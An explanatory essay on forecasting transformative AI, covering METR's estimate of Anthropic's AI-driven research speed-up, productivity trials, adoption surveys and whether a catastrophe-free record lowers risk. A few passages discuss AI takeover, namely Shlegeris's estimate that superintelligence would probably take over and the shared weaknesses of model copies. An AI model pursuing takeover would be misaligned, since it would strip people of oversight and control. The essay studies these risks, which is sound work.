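METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on that material, which they did. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure is missing. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and help other companies go faster.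 He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

Outsiders therefore have a public benchmark result and must take METR's word for the rest. There is good reason to trust METR here, because it was free to publish its main conclusions and had no payment at stake. But anyone who uses the 80% figure in a calculation is relying on a guess whose basis they can't examine.

### Why doubled progress may need tenfold labour

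Cotra argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, it must have made each researcher much more than twice as productive.

Cotra assumes that a model's capability depends on the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the methods, which Anthropic has called "compute multipliers". Suppose progress used to be one unit a year, and each factor contributed half. Training compute is still growing at its old pace, so it still contributes half a unit a year. For total progress to double to two units, better methods have to contribute one and a half, three times as much as before. If methods had contributed two-thirds of the earlier growth, they would have to contribute 2.5 times as much. She allows for a range of 2 to 3 times.

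Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, and assumes that labour and experiments matter equally:

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

If computing power is no greater than it would have been anyway, doubling the output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

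The last step is to account for easy ideas running out. Faster research uses them up sooner, and each further improvement then takes more work. Hiring and extra computing power made up for this at the old pace, but staff numbers are not growing any faster than before, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the uplift may have to be about 10x after several months of faster progress.

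She compares this to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. That would get more done than giving each researcher nine colleagues, because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

The forecast date depends heavily on whether uplift is 2x or 10x. In Kokotajlo's simple model, a starting uplift of 10x leaves just over one doubling to AC, or about five months. This calculation mixes two kinds of uplift, since Kokotajlo's figure is for coding and Cotra's is for research labour in general, but coding uplift is probably the higher of the two.

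A small change in METR's figure changes Cotra's a lot. The table repeats her first two steps for different overall speed-ups, assuming that methods produced half of the earlier growth and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall progress | Progress in methods | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.6x | 2.6x |
| 1.4x | 1.8x | 3.2x |
| 2x | 3x | 9x |
| 3x | 5x | 25x |

METR would not be surprised by either 1.3x or 3x, so its assessment is compatible with a labour uplift of either 3x or 25x. Cotra notes that her 10x is surprisingly close to the 12x Anthropic's staff reported. Because the range is so wide, the match only weakly supports either number.

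### From 1.7x to 2027

Lifland and colleagues asked what METR's estimate implied for SAR. A 1.9x speed-up is 0.9 above the old pace, and adding 80% of that 0.9 to the old pace of 1 reproduces their figure of about 1.7x for AI's contribution alone. That AI speed-up put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the group had thought the scenario was running ahead of reality.

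Their model produces many simulated futures, each with its own assumptions about quantities such as how quickly AI's research taste improves. Fewer than 4% of the futures from Kokotajlo's August settings reached 1.7x by November. The group discarded the futures that didn't match METR's estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for SAR was February 2027.

The date is so early because only unusual futures reach 1.7x by November. In these futures, AI has typically matched the research taste of a median human researcher by September and goes on to speed up its own improvement. The dates became later when the group also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, because this removed many futures that met only the November condition, and those had usually been accelerating even more steeply.

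The group compared this result with several simpler extrapolations:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model, 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste improves at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Software uplift gained per ECI point keeps rising | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
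| Self-reported labour uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

No author simply adopted February as a forecast, and the overall forecast was only for some point in 2027. Most of the simpler methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which is a reason to think their dates are too late. The methods also rely heavily on figures from one company, so they would all be wrong if those figures were misleading.

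Filtering is a form of Bayes' rule that treats the 1.7x speed-up as certain and gives every future that doesn't match it a probability of zero. METR's estimate is much less certain. Suppose Kokotajlo had given a speed-up of 1.7x or more a 4% chance. Suppose also that METR had a 60% chance of reporting a doubling if the true AI-driven speed-up was that large, and a 10% chance if it was smaller. The likelihood ratio is 6, so his 4% should rise to 20%, which leaves 80% on futures that the filter throws out. Reaching 50% would take a ratio of 24.

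The group can reply that 4% was too low. It came from one model, whose builders knew that it left things out. A surprise this large is evidence that the model was wrong, so a forecaster who had kept some probability for that possibility would now give it much more weight. But the February date comes from the same model, so she should trust the date less too. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but could not reach strong conclusions.

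How soon SAR arrives also depends on whether faster progress leads to further acceleration. Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in the last year. If it stays at that pace, the next two years' worth will take another year. Rodriguez describes an alternative in which the next two years' worth takes six months, the next three months, and the next six weeks. Since 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on adds up to 12 months, any amount of further progress would fit into a single year.

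No real process could follow that series to the end, but a few steps of it would be enough for SAR. METR's failure to find a bottleneck is some evidence that the first steps are possible. Cotra's point that ideas get harder to find is a reason to doubt that the steps will come so quickly, because each would need a larger increase in labour than the last. The 2027 dates depend on which effect is stronger, and the public report omits most of the evidence METR used to judge this.

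### Is Anthropic really twice as fast?

METR's estimate compares Anthropic's models with its earlier ones. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4x. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible reasons for the difference between the two estimates. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, so that part of the apparent acceleration is catching up. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make the comparison with its own past the better one.

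The philosopher Toby Ord arrives at 1.4x in a different way. As Rodriguez reports, he points out that the Mythos model came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Suppose an index that used to rise 10 points a year rises 19, and 5 of those points come from a single large run. The underlying pace is then 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one, so a forecaster should expect a rise of about 14 points next year.

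If overall progress is 1.4 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the gain, the AI-driven speed-up is about 1.3x. That is the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for the year, so he would have had little reason to change his mind in November.

There are good replies to Ord. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris says the benchmark trend was only the main part of METR's case that Anthropic did not redact, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. A single jump also fits the later models badly, since adding them raised the estimate from 1.7x to 1.9x. The economist Karthik Tadepalli used public data to check the comparison with other companies, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced.

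Almost every version of METR's own analysis gave a figure of around 2, though the full range was 1.1 to 2.9. A doubling is therefore more likely than 1.4x, but not by enough for an outsider to ignore the lower figure. She could reasonably calculate a date from each and weight the results, which will give a later date and a wider spread than the filtered model does.

### Do the benchmarks overstate it?

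The AECI mostly measures tasks whose answers are easy to check. METR lists this as one reason it may have overestimated the acceleration. If AI companies have become especially good at training models for such tasks, scores could rise twice as fast while the models' performance on harder kinds of research improves at the old pace.

Redwood Research found very long time horizons on easily checked tasks, which supports part of this worry. But it also says the gap between METR's tasks and random internal tasks, a factor of two or three, doesn't seem to be growing quickly. A growing gap would be far more serious than a constant one. A constant gap of three delays a date by about 1.6 doublings, or six months if horizons double every four months, and doesn't affect the growth rate.

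Naam thinks the gap is growing, and bases this on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. He uses little Anthropic data because the company has not released comparable figures. His evidence therefore doesn't directly contradict METR's, but it does suggest that forecasters should be careful about generalizing from one company's benchmark scores to research in the rest of the industry.

Benchmarks can also miss progress. METR notes that AECI growth has sometimes understated the growth in real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where METR found that scores had not started rising much faster even as AI began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. So correcting for the faults of benchmarks would not necessarily make a date later.

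### How much are the staff reports worth?

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls behind the 12x figure as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's productivity is not the same as the company's speed.

In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's own research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

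In that report, Anthropic used the survey to argue that the risk was low. AI Futures uses similar surveys to argue that AC is near. METR's criticisms apply equally to both uses, and a forecaster who accepts self-reports only when they support her view isn't treating them as evidence.

The polls may still be useful for measuring change. According to The Indian Express, 12x was about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with the Mythos 5 model. If the same people exaggerated by the same amount both times, AI's contribution did grow quickly. But using 12x as a starting value would be a mistake, because Kokotajlo's simple model would then put AC only four months away, and nobody at METR or Anthropic has described the company's systems as that close to replacing its engineers.

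### Should anyone have been surprised?

thezvi's complaint that people should have revised their dates earlier has some specific evidence behind it. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x in the system card for its Opus 5.5 model, as thezvi points out. The Haiku 5.5 card then gave 1.7x. He also found it strange that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

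Someone who had believed the Haiku card should barely change their date after reading METR's report, which only moved the figure from 1.7x to 1.9x. Someone who had ignored the card because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and might exaggerate had more reason to revise hers, since outsiders with access to the data broadly agreed with it. But the cards and METR's estimate both rely on Anthropic's benchmark scores, so neither reader should count them as independent evidence.

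The suspicion that Anthropic exaggerated is also doubtful. METR reviewed the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic had written publicly that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures, so the public statement was true but not very informative.

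Even if thezvi is right that many forecasters were too slow, their November dates aren't necessarily wrong. Greenblatt, for one, says he was seriously wrong about this year, and now sees the report as a big reason to expect superintelligence within one to two years.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Cotra explains that the company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI and not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

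On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, five days after METR's report, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that the company had met it. Both statements can be true, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, because the card is about one released model, while the filing is about the company's overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build next.

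The filing is therefore mostly a forecast by people with better information than outsiders have. It is a reason to expect fast progress to continue, but it provides no new measurement that confirms METR's estimate.

Dates and risks need separate treatment. The evidence led several people to bring their dates forward by years, but in its other report from the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. METR also thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already.

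For later models, faster progress leaves less time to check each one before it helps to build the next. Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year, and thinks that AI would probably take over if they did. Together, these estimates imply a chance of more than one in six that superintelligence arrives within a year and then takes over. METR's report is mainly evidence about when superintelligence will arrive. Someone who agreed with Shlegeris about the date but thought superintelligence had only a 5% chance of taking over if built would put the combined chance at less than 2%.

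On 5 November, McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish "in the coming weeks" its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, along with new safety and security measures. The analysis would help forecasters most if it explained how the company separates AI's contribution to the speed-up from other causes. That separation is the part of METR's assessment that matters most for the 2027 dates, and it may also be the part Anthropic is least willing to publish.

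## Do weak results at work mean that advanced AI is further away?

AI has changed work much less dramatically outside the AI companies than at Anthropic. Many people say AI makes them more productive, but few companies can find the gain in their accounts. Some forecasters see this as a reason to expect advanced AI later. Whether they are right depends partly on how well people judge AI's effect on their own productivity, and partly on how much of one person's gain should show up in a company's accounts.

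### Experienced programmers misjudged what AI did for them

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. The participants were sixteen programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. On average, they had worked on their project for five years.

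The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, a simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts to predict the result.

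| | Effect of AI on the time a task takes |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The programmers could generally tell long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long a task would take with AI had a correlation of 0.64 with the time it took. But they were wrong about whether AI helped, even after weeks of using it. They never did the same task both with and without AI, so they had nothing to check their impression against. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which could make the work feel faster than it was.

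Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers already knew their projects very well, and the projects were huge, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The AI lacked knowledge of the projects' unwritten practices. It was also unreliable: programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The fifth cause was overconfidence, since programmers kept using a tool that they wrongly thought was saving them time.

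The trial doesn't show that AI slowed down programmers in general, as Becker and colleagues caution. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been close to zero. But the programmers believed AI had saved them 20% of their time, and a saving that large is far outside the interval. Forecasters should therefore discount self-reports even from heavy users, including the 50% productivity boost that Anthropic's engineers claimed in late 2025, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*.

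### The follow-up lost the people AI helped most

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of whom had been in the first. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI now reduced the time a task took by 18% for the returning programmers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

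METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers turned the study down because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they feared having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

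Leaving out even one such task can greatly change the result. Suppose a programmer has nine tasks that each take two hours with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI and two with it. All ten would take 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If she keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

But 47% isn't necessarily right either, because without AI she might never have done the long task, which may not have been worth 20 hours of her time. The forum post *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and people, using assumptions that deliberately favour AI, and estimates a speed-up of about 20%. So the true gain could be several times as large as the measured one because of selection, but the data give little reason to believe in a tenfold gain.

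For the ten programmers who came back, the estimated effect of AI went from a slowdown to a clear speed-up in under a year. This is only weak evidence that the tools had improved, because the intervals overlap and those ten may be the ones who liked AI least or needed the money most. A forecaster who moved her date later because of the first trial should probably have undone part of that change after the second.

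### More code, a little more software

Records of what programmers produce avoid the problem of self-reports, but someone has to decide what to count. In June 2025 the technology chief of a mid-sized software company asked his engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, and chose to measure it in pull requests, which are proposed changes to the company's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

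The company did not get its doubling until the tenth month, when the average active developer reached 44 pull requests a month, up from 21. Part of that rise was a company-wide trend, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with other developers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is a 46% gain. Developers gained only about 12% when they first started using AI, and the rest came as they used it more. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, but He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

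A slow rise like this has two possible explanations, and they have different implications for a forecast date. Developers may have needed months to learn how to use the tools, in which case early results at other companies will understate what AI can already do. Or the tools may have improved, since Anthropic released three stronger models during the study. He and colleagues tried to separate the two effects but couldn't. When they tested a made-up release date in a month with no new model, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones.

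Other parts of the company did not speed up to match. Pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that got a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. AI did more of the reviewing instead. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality didn't collapse, but this measure would miss defects that take longer to appear. The change in reviewing matters more for estimating risk than for estimating timelines, because people now read less of the code that AI writes.

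He and colleagues describe their result as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, because the company was enthusiastic about AI and put no limit on spending. They also have no measure of what the extra code was worth.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) comes closer to measuring that. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every type of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180% more commits (small recorded changes to code), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (finished versions that people can install). Demirer and colleagues also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps did not rise. Either the extra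 apps were poor or users hadn't discovered them yet, and the data don't show which.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, found a similar gap with a different method. They trained a program to recognise AI-written code and estimated that AI writes 29% of new functions in Python, a popular programming language, in the United States. But they estimated that this increased developers' output by only 3.6%.

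### Why a bottleneck hides how good the AI is

Demirer and colleagues attribute their result to the parts of the job that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a product is ready. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which is so low that more of one can do little to make up for a shortage of the other.

A simplified version with one stage and equal weights shows how much this matters. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula in economics is:

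finished software = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human work⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of human work stays at 1, then AI that writes more code has the following effect:

| Code written | Finished software |
|---|---|
| 1x | 1x |
| 2.8x | 1.24x |
| 10x | 1.26x |
| Unlimited | 1.26x |

In this example, a tool that writes nearly three times as much code produces almost the same amount of finished software as one that writes an unlimited amount, so nobody could work out how good the AI was from the number of releases. The equal weights are only an illustration, but any weights would give the same pattern as long as the elasticity is this low.

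A company whose engineers still do all the reviewing and deciding hasn't reached Automated Coder (AC). But we can't tell from the output figures whether people do that work because AI is bad at it or because the company hasn't tried giving it to AI. The company that He and colleagues studied gave much of its reviewing to AI within months.

### Profits and adoption

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Of those who use AI in their own work, 80% said it had made them more productive. Only 37% of respondents said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of large companies using AI agents beyond the pilot stage rose from 27% to 40%.

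The flat 37% could hide growth if the companies that already benefited now benefit more. But the share reporting a significant effect worth at least 5% of profit was also flat, at about 6%. The 80% figure may be inflated, as the estimates by METR's programmers were. It could also be accurate, with people using the time saved to write longer documents or finishing work earlier.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reported even smaller effects in a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week. If AI doubled what a person got done in that time, her output over a 40-hour week would rise by just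 under 4%. With so little use, we would expect even excellent AI to have only a small effect.

Adoption figures have misled people more directly. The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have recently used AI. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* used the survey to estimate that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%. It called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy".

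The Census Bureau was changing its question that same month. As Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains, it had been asking about AI "in producing goods or services" and now asked about any business function. A bakery that used a chatbot to write job advertisements might well have answered no before and yes afterwards, so the two series aren't comparable. On the new question, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to the figures in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, Willison's averages went from around 30% in February to 41% in October. (The bureau has since changed the wording again, following a presidential order, and now asks about "Super Intelligence". The next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%.)

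The measured level of AI use also depends on whether larger firms count for more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, puts use around the end of 2025 at 18% of firms, or 32% if firms are weighted by number of employees. Neither figure measures how much a firm uses AI, since a firm that summarises the occasional email and a firm that has automated its customer service both count as users.

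Even the recent growth was not much of a surprise, because firms had already told the bureau their plans. According to a government study reported by TechInformed, just over 20% of firms expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption in the first half of 2025 had also matched firms' plans. Firms did overestimate in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to grow by a quarter in six months and it grew by 14%. But someone who knew firms' plans at the end of 2025 would have learned very little about AI from seeing them carried out.

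### The case for later dates

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the best-known argument that AI will transform the economy slowly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes three stages: progress in AI methods, the products companies build with them, and adoption. Different things limit the speed of each stage. To adopt a product, for example, a hospital has to test it, train staff, settle who is liable for mistakes and often reorganise how it works, and a better model doesn't make any of that much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and expect its large economic effects to take decades.

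Most of this argument is about when AI will have effects, and it is compatible with very capable AI arriving soon. But Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that slow adoption holds back capability. Much of what an AI would need to know to do a job is unwritten, and developers can only learn it by putting systems to work. Where mistakes are dangerous, they have to deploy those systems gradually, as the makers of self-driving cars found. If this is right, slow adoption this year is a reason to expect less capable AI in later years.

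Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have clarified their position more than they have changed it since publishing "AI as Normal Technology". In November 2025, they and members of the AI Futures Project published a joint article in *Asterisk* magazine about what they agreed on. Both sides accepted that AI might keep failing at ordinary tasks for years. They also agreed that a much stronger form of AGI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it soon.

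Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, bases his later dates on his own use of AI. In a June 2025 essay he described spending around a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his work, for example by editing transcripts. They were often fairly good at first, but they never got better. A human assistant learns from feedback on mistakes, whereas a model starts each session with the same abilities, and longer instructions are a poor substitute for practice. Patel thought this was the main reason that large companies weren't using AI to transform their work. He guessed that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by about 2032.

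In December 2025 he explicitly rejected the idea that companies are merely slow to adopt AI. He argued that a real AI worker would be easier to hire than a person, because it could read all of a company's files in minutes and the company could copy it once it had learned the job. Employers hire people all the time even though hiring is slow and risky, so if they aren't hiring AI in the same way, the most likely reason is that AI can't yet do the work. He expected AI companies to release early forms of on-the-job learning within a year, but thought that matching humans at it could take another five to ten years.

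Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the self-driving team at Tesla, emphasises reliability. In an October 2025 interview with Patel, he said that AGI was still about a decade away. He had seen impressive demonstrations of self-driving cars more than ten years earlier, and most of the work came after them. He said that going from a system that works 90% of the time to one that works 99% of the time takes about as much effort as reaching 90% did, and that going from 99% to 99.9% takes about as much again.

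Reliability matters most in long jobs. Suppose a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish only 37% of such jobs, and one that gets 99.9% right will finish 90%. If each tenfold cut in the error rate took two years, an agent at 90% per step today would need four years to reach 99.9%. This calculation is too pessimistic for agents that notice and repair their own mistakes, as people do and coding agents increasingly can.

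Karpathy soon changed his mind about coding. In January 2026 he wrote that within a few weeks he had gone from writing about 80% of his code by hand to leaving about 80% of it to agents. In February he said that coding agents had basically not worked before December and had basically worked since. His change of mind shows how quickly a judgment based on a few months of frustrating use can go out of date. It doesn't refute his forecast of a decade, because software is unusually easy to test compared with the work in most jobs.

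### Two explanations for the same disappointment

People who expect later dates often cite all of these arguments together, but Patel's conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's. If companies would hire an excellent AI worker at once, as Patel argues, their weak results show that no such worker exists yet. But those results are little evidence of how good AI is if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that companies would be slow to use even an excellent one. A forecaster who attributes more of the disappointment to slow organisations can therefore use less of it as evidence of weak AI.

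Evidence from the company that He and colleagues studied supports both sides. The company had unlimited budgets and a boss who demanded results, yet it took ten months to double a simple count of pull requests. That fits the idea that organisations need time. But by the end, around 90% of its pull requests were labelled as written by AI, up from almost none before the mandate. As Patel would predict, people adopted AI very quickly for a job it could do.

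Forecasters can expect advanced AI soon without expecting companies in general to adopt AI quickly. In the AI Futures Project's scenarios, AI first speeds up research inside an AI company, and most other workplaces change later. Both these forecasters and those who expect advanced AI later would expect a flat year for corporate profits, so such a year can't do much to settle their disagreement.

Suppose a forecaster gives AC a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. She then learns that the share of companies reporting any profit from AI stayed flat this year. Beforehand, she would have given a flat share an 85% chance if AC arrives by the end of 2028 and a 95% chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.89, so her estimate falls from 40% to 37%.

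A jump in profits would have changed her estimate more. It had a 15% chance if AC is coming by 2028 and a 5% chance otherwise, a ratio of 3, so her estimate would have risen to 67%. She should therefore lower her estimate a little after each disappointing year and raise it a lot after a single very good one.

The ratio changes as the date approaches. For the middle of 2028, she might put the chance of profits still being flat at 50% if AC is only months away and 90% if it isn't. Flat profits would then lower her estimate from 37% to 25%. The ratio also depends on the milestone. Years of flat profits are better evidence against AGI as the Forecasting Research Institute defines it, which has to be on sale and affordable, than against a milestone that an AI company could reach privately. For a forecast of AI's effect on jobs or GDP, slow adoption is direct evidence and deserves much more weight.

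### Failures that would be better evidence

Weak results are poor evidence about when advanced AI will arrive if they come from a company where staff barely use AI, or where lawyers held up the contract for six months. The best places to look for stronger evidence are teams that are keen to use AI, can easily afford it and don't need outside approval.

AI companies come closest to this. If engineers at the leading company became no faster during a year in which benchmark scores kept rising, slow adoption would be an unlikely explanation. The forecaster might give that result a 15% chance if AC is coming by 2028 and a 50% chance if it isn't, which would lower her probability of AC by 2028 from 40% to 17%. In the OpenAI data that Naam uses, agents improved more slowly on real research tasks than on METR's, which is a mild example of this kind of failure. METR's findings at Anthropic point the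 other way.

One could test Patel's argument by giving an agent the same job for six months, with feedback and a way to store notes, and counting the corrections it needs each month. A new employee would need fewer over time. If the agent needed as many in the sixth month as in the first, and newer models did no better, that would be good evidence against AGI arriving soon. It would be weaker evidence against AC, since a company might get by with agents that don't learn if it replaces them with better ones every few months.

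The most relevant measure for Karpathy's argument is how often each new model makes serious mistakes on long jobs. If that rate stayed the same while benchmark scores improved, later dates for advanced AI would be more likely. Later dates would also be more likely if companies that had stopped checking AI's work had to start again because too much was going wrong.

He and colleagues found one result that might become such evidence. In code that the company had started since 2022, adopting AI raised developers' output by 44%. In older code the gain was only 12% and not statistically significant, although the developers, tools and boss were the same. METR's first trial also found AI unhelpful in old and complicated projects. The older code also uses older technology, so its age may not be the cause. The data end in April 2026, and if the gap is still there after another year of better models,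 it will be hard to attribute to slow adoption.

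## How much reassurance does a record without catastrophe give?

Weak profits and slow adoption are mainly evidence about AI timelines. People arguing about risk often point out that chatbots have been in wide use since late 2022 and no AI system has killed a large part of humanity. How much this should lower a risk estimate depends on how likely the same record would be if AI were dangerous.

### The rule of three

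Surgeons have the same problem when no patient has yet died from a new operation. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend a simple formula in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If n patients have had an operation without a certain complication, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. After 100 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 3%.

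Statisticians call this the rule of three. If every operation has the same probability p of killing the patient, and the operations are independent, the chance of n operations without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record of that length would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

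When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Eypasch and colleagues recommend the formula for samples of more than 30 patients. With 30 patients, it gives 10%, while the exact answer is 9.5%.

The limit is much higher than a best guess, and it doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower. That claim would require a prior, which is an opinion about the rate formed before the first operation. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that even priors meant to express no opinion can lead to conflicting estimates when the event has not yet occurred. For example, a prior that treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely gives an estimated risk of about 1% after 100 clean operations. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about 0.5%.

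The same paper warns that using the upper limit to be on the safe side can backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when people combine several limits. Suppose a hospital watches for ten complications and sees none in 100 operations. The limit for each is 3%, and the ten limits add up to 30%. But none of the 100 operations had any of the ten complications, so the rule gives a limit of 3% for all ten together.

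### Why the rule doesn't work for AI

To use the rule for AI, a forecaster has to decide what counts as a trial. If she counts years, she has about four, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 53% a year. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, so the calculation rules out almost nothing.

When every run of an AI system is counted, a record without catastrophe puts a tiny upper limit on the risk per run, but next year's risk also depends on the number of runs. If use grows fivefold every year, next year will have four times as many runs as all earlier years combined. The limit of 3 expected catastrophes for as many runs as there have been so far then becomes 3 × 4, or 12, for next year. A clean record therefore gives little reassurance by itself when most of the runs are still to come, although a limit of 12 is no reason to expect even one catastrophe.

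The rule also assumes that every trial carries the same risk. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a good record from a model that couldn't hack into a bank is poor evidence about a model that can. The risk also changes with how people use AI. Early users mostly asked chatbots for text, but many now give agents passwords and let them act. Thomas (2016) made the same point about self-driving cars in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*. Their safe miles count as evidence only if the cars drive "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as people do.

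A clean record also depends on the people who check the AI's work. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, people reviewed a shrinking share of the code changes, so each change could have become riskier even if the AI stayed the same. Conversely, if safeguards improve, an old record could overstate the current risk.

Finally, the runs are not independent, because copies of a model share its weaknesses. If a rare instruction would make one copy dangerous, it would probably make all of them dangerous. A million runs in which nobody gives that instruction do not test for this weakness.

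Even if the risk is constant, a few years without a catastrophe are only weak evidence about which of two low rates is correct. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk of catastrophe is either 1% or 0.1%, with equal probability. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is 95.1% at the higher rate and 99.5% at the lower one, so her probability for the higher rate falls only from 50% to 48.9%. She would need more than 250 such years for a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of the lower rate.

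### Danger now, danger later or no danger

A forecaster can do better by writing down what she thinks might be true and asking how well each possibility predicted the quiet years. Suppose she starts with three:

- **Danger now** (20%): AI at today's level of capability has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe each year.
- **Danger later** (30%): AI will cause a catastrophe, but only above a level of capability that it hasn't reached.
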